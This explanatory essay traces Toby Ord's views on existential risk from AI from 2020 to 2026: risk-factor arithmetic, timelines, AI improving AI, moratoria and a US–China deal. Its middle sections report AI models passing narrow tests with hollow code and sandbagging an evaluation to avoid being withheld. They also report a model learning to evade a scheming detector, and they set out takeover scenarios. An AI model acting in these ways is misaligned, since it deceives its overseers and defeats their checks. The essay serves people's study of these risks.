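| A system with the wrong goals takes permanent control | A direct risk, under unaligned AI |
| A race to build AI leads developers to neglect safety | The race is a risk factor for unaligned AI |
| AI helps someone design a virus that ends civilisation | AI is a risk factor, and the virus counts under engineered pandemics |
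| AI surveillance keeps a tyranny in power forever | A direct risk, under other human-caused risks |
| A safe AI system helps prevent a pandemic | AI is a security factor |

### How risk factors act through AI

Ord did not publish the following calculation, but it uses his figures. AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in his total. If a race between countries raises the risk from AI by a tenth, Ord's 10% already includes that increase, so the risk without the race would be 10% ÷ 1.1, or about 9.1%. The race adds about 0.9 of a percentage point, whereas a condition that raised the risk from nuclear war by a tenth would add only 0.009.

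The result depends heavily on the estimate for AI:

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Added by a condition that raises it by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 30%, three times Ord's figure | 2.7 points |
| 10%, Ord's figure | 0.9 points |
| 2%, the lower figure Ord discussed | 0.2 points |
| 0.05%, Fodor's figure | 0.005 points |

The same is true of great-power war, which Ord thought contributed about a tenth of the total, or 1.7 percentage points. If war worsens every danger in the same proportion, one of those points comes from AI. Someone who put the risk from AI at 2% and kept Ord's other figures would have a total of about 9%, a tenth of which is 0.9 points. A factor that affected only nuclear war would stay the same size whatever the estimate of AI risk.

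## How Ord's later talks and interviews treat AI, 2024 to 2026

The size of any risk factor that acts through AI depends on whether Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is still fair. He has discussed the figure in talks and interviews since the book came out but has not replaced it.

### *The Precipice Revisited*

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed how the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had each changed since he finished *The Precipice* about five years earlier.

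For AI, he picked out three changes, the first of which was in the technology. In 2019 the leading systems were agents that learned to win games such as Go by playing them repeatedly, and the takeover scenario in the book features an agent of this kind. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting the next word in text written by people. They don't pursue goals in the same way, so Ord thought his scenario no longer directly applied.

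Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, but he didn't think they had to. A company could use a capable system that wasn't an agent to help with safety research, or governments could ban advanced agents and still benefit from other AI. The models had been trained on around a trillion words, including many in which people judge each other's behaviour. When he wrote The Precipice, it was unclear how anyone could get something as complicated as human values into a machine. Ord now thought the machines had the information, and that the hard part was getting those values to guide what they do.

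Ord also argued that training on human writing brings a model up to the human level quickly, but that the model may then level off unless somebody finds a new approach. An agent that learns Go by playing against itself doesn't rely on human examples, so this reason for leveling off doesn't apply to it.

Ord was more worried about the race to build these systems. Until 2023, the race was mainly between AI labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Then Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, and released a chatbot that threatened a journalist and an AI ethics researcher. Ord feared that large companies that understood the danger less well would push the labs into risky releases, resist useful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system looked too dangerous.

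Governments had also begun to pay attention. Within 16 months, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute. In the same period, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

Ord thought the effect of language models was mixed, the race to develop AI was bad and the developments in AI governance were good. He called the overall picture "mixed". He declined to give new risk estimates. He had rounded his earlier ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and said that none had changed by that much.

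Ord's scale is so coarse that he could have decided the risk from AI had doubled to 20% without changing the published figure, even though the extra ten percentage points would exceed all the other risks in his table combined.

### Risk factors without the name

The term "risk factor" does not appear in the talk or in the long interviews Ord gave in November 2025 and July 2026. The titles of his forum posts from October 2025 to March 2026 are all about AI scaling and timelines.

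He still reasons in much the same way. In the talk, Ord classed AI that helps someone engineer a virus under pandemics, because the virus would do the damage. He said that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but that language models increase the number who could, and so the chance that at least one of them wants to. He classed the race between companies under AI, as something that makes a direct risk worse.

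Ord discussed great-power war under the heading of nuclear weapons. He quoted the book's description of such a war as "almost unthinkable" this decade, and said the situation since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had become markedly worse than anyone anticipated when he wrote it. He also expected nuclear arsenals to grow, because the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026.

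In 2020, Ord thought war did most of its harm by increasing other dangers, such as AI. He later discussed war only under the heading of nuclear weapons, which left out that harm, and he did not discuss how the war in Ukraine might affect cooperation on AI.

The limits on chip exports are also hard to classify. Ord counted them as a sign of serious governance, but they are also part of the rivalry between the United States and China and could speed up a race. By 2026 he thought they might even strengthen China's chip makers over ten years by protecting them from competition.

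### From language models back to agents

In a June 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Ord whether the risk had drifted above or below 1 in 10, and Ord said he wasn't sure. He thought it fortunate that the easiest way to build capable AI involved imitating human values and reasoning, and that the result was "not an agent by default". Nobody had chosen this route for safety, and Ord thought such luck had done more to determine how safe people were than any deliberate effort. But he also saw evidence that companies would cut corners to win the race.

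The high cost of running AI might also help with safety. Companies had begun to improve their models by letting them work longer on each question, because training larger ones seemed to bring disappointing gains. In Ord's example, a system that might have cost $1 an hour to run could cost $10,000 an hour if its extra abilities came entirely from working longer. Wiblin pointed out that researchers could then study a dangerous system before anyone had the computing power to run enough copies for a takeover. Ord agreed, but expected the price to fall.

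By November 2025 he was less reassured about agents. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Within Reason*, he said that AI systems had become "more like agents again", which he found sad. Companies were now training language models further by rewarding correct answers in programming and mathematics. Ord compared the result to a clever pupil who cares only about marks. A system that can see the three tests its program has to pass may write a program that passes those tests and does nothing else.

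Some systems had also deceived people in pursuit of their own goals, which researchers call scheming. Ord described work by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which OpenAI's model o3 learned that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a test, and did badly on purpose. Researchers could see why because the model reasoned in plain English before it answered. Ord also described an experiment in which OpenAI tried to train a model not to scheme. By the end, a detector found no scheming, but the model was still scheming and had only learned to evade the detector.

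Ord listed four main ways AI could lead to catastrophe. A system with the wrong goals might take over, or a person might use an obedient system to seize power. Someone might build a biological weapon with AI's advice. AI systems might also out-earn people until the systems held most of the money, and eventually most of the power. Ord didn't know which was most dangerous, and said that some attempts to solve one problem would make another worse. He called AI as a whole "too nebulous to be a specific threat", and compared it to biology, which is not a threat in the way a particular bioweapon is.

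In 2024 Ord discussed AI-assisted bioweapons under pandemics, but he later listed them under AI. Either classification is reasonable, but anyone adding up the risks has to choose one to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

### What events have overtaken

Ord had already said in the *Within Reason* interview that rewarding models for correct answers was helping them pass the human level in coding and mathematics. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed a result that supports this. An OpenAI model had used a previously unnoticed connection between two areas of mathematics to disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned how to place points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Ord was impressed because mathematicians had worked on the problem without solving it.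 The result is evidence against a plateau at the human level, at least in mathematics.

Ord still had a narrower doubt, arguing that AI had not yet shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. Erdős had already posed the question about points, so answering it doesn't test either ability.

The fact that language models are not agents by default is also much less reassuring than it was. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said they were "rocking the profession".

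Ord told 80,000 Hours that by July 2026, AI coding systems could do much of the programming needed to create the next AI. This meant that systems of the kind he had compared to a pupil who cares only about marks were helping to build their successors.

### When Ord expects transformative AI

In the July 2026 interview, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant systems that are capable of taking over the world and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20%. His 80% interval ran from about three years to 100 years or more.

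In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that there isn't enough evidence to pin it down. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting it soon, at one point had an 80% interval of nine months to 14 years. Ord wants people to take the width of that interval seriously.

Ord gave several reasons why it might take longer than many people in AI expect. Computing power has grown quickly partly because companies spent more and chip factories switched to AI chips, and neither can continue at the same pace. Companies have already trained models on most of what people have written. Training models by rewarding correct answers works best when a computer can check the answers. To learn to run a café that way, a system might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

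Ord also thought there was at least a 10% chance that people would delay transformative AI beyond 2040 by deciding not to build it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the interview, lists 14 common mistakes, including forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will".

### The 1 in 10 recalculated

Ord has not published a new estimate of AI risk to go with these dates. The following calculation uses his figures but is not his own. His interval leaves roughly a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, so the chance that it arrives within a century is about 90%. The table compares this with his 2020 estimate.

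| | Chance that the AI arrives within a century | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord in 2020 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| New arrival date, same danger | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| New arrival date, same total | 90% | 11% | 10% |

If the risk from AI is 18% and nothing else in Ord's table changes, total existential risk rises to about 25%. A race that raises the risk from AI by a tenth would then add about 1.6 percentage points to the total, compared with 0.9 with his earlier AI estimate.

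In 2020 Ord asked about anything more intelligent than humanity, whereas his 2026 definition requires a system that could take over the world, which is a reason to expect a higher chance of catastrophe once such a system exists. The 90% may also be slightly too high, since Ord said at one point that his interval extended beyond 100 years.

Anyone who accepts the new dates and keeps the 1 in 10 estimate has to argue that the danger from each such system has fallen by almost half. Ord's points about human values and readable reasoning support some fall, but the scheming he described and the race between companies make one that large hard to defend.

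### AI that improves AI

Many of the forecasts that put AI soonest assume it will speed up its own development. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code until it is far beyond human control, perhaps within a day. Ord told 80,000 Hours that an "intelligence explosion" was unlikely but credible. AI can speed up programming, but he thought research might also need rare, original ideas, such as modelling intelligence on networks of simple connected units, and AI had not shown it could produce those. Even if it could do everything human researchers do, progress might slow as the systems became more complex.

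The version AI companies now have in mind is more gradual, with people and AI working together. Ord considers this somewhat safer, because people can watch what is happening and correct it, but he still sees four dangers:

- AI may speed up work on its own capabilities more than work on alignment and governance, so people would be less prepared for each new level of AI.
- A misaligned system could pass its goals on to the systems it helps to build.
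- Society could miss the intermediate systems whose smaller disasters would have shown it what to regulate.
- A company one year ahead of its rivals could gain the equivalent of a five-year lead, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

Ord's colleague Tom Davidson thinks the most likely result is about five years of progress in one year, after which it levels off. Ord said the important thing is the position people are in at that point, because they might still be able to control the AI. By the definition in *The Precipice*, this acceleration is mainly a risk factor, because it makes unaligned AI or a would-be dictator more likely to destroy humanity's potential but doesn't destroy it by itself.

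### A moratorium and a deal with China

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. He had already discussed lessons from earlier scientific moratoria in Forethought's *Inference scaling, AI agents, and moratoria*. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because people expect a pause to end after a set time, whereas a moratorium can last until they choose to lift it. He would want at least half the world's people to think building superintelligence is a good idea. He pointed out that even a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, which he said was more than in the Second World War, and that few people are working to prevent it.

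Ord doesn't know exactly where a moratorium should set the limit. Governments could set a ceiling on capability, limit how much it grows each year, or cap the computing power that companies use to automate their own research. Wiblin worried that chips would pile up during a moratorium and that many companies would reach the limit together, ready to race once the moratorium ended. Ord replied that governments could also stop ASML from making the machines that produce advanced chips. ASML may be the only company they would need to restrict. He thought a moratorium might become easier to keep as people got used to it, but accepted that it could backfire.

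Wiblin suggested a smaller step, a ban on research that makes AI's reasoning unreadable, and Ord supported it. Ord thought researchers might come to see such work as shameful. He argued that scientists could probably clone people but don't because they think it's wrong.

In the *Within Reason* interview, Ord said that if he ran the United States he would first make the leading AI companies explain what their new models do and allow inspections. Then he would seek a deal with China. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence is credible in the long run, because neither country wants AI to kill its people. An immediate deal on AI that improves AI might be harder.

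Some Americans would rather build superintelligence first and use it to disarm China. Ord thinks this would fail, because China would see that its nuclear weapons were about to become useless and would have a strong incentive to threaten to use them. If he is right, a race for superintelligence raises the risk of nuclear war as well as the risk from unaligned AI. A deal that ended the race would lower both, so it would be a security factor.

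Each country would need to check that the other was keeping its promise. Ord recalled that during the Cold War the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. The United States and China could each bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test each other's chips, and then either destroy them all or give them to an international organisation for humanitarian work. This would show how many chips each country had given up but not how many it had left, so it could slow a race but not prove that nobody was building superintelligence.

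A deal also depends on governments becoming frightened in time, which Ord expects if progress is gradual. He said that following COVID-19 closely in early 2020 had put him only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. But in his 2024 talk he had drawn a gloomier lesson from the pandemic, that people unite against a common threat for only a few months before they divide along national and political lines. Diplomats would have to settle most of a treaty's details before the public became alarmed, and the treaty would have to survive after the alarm had passed.
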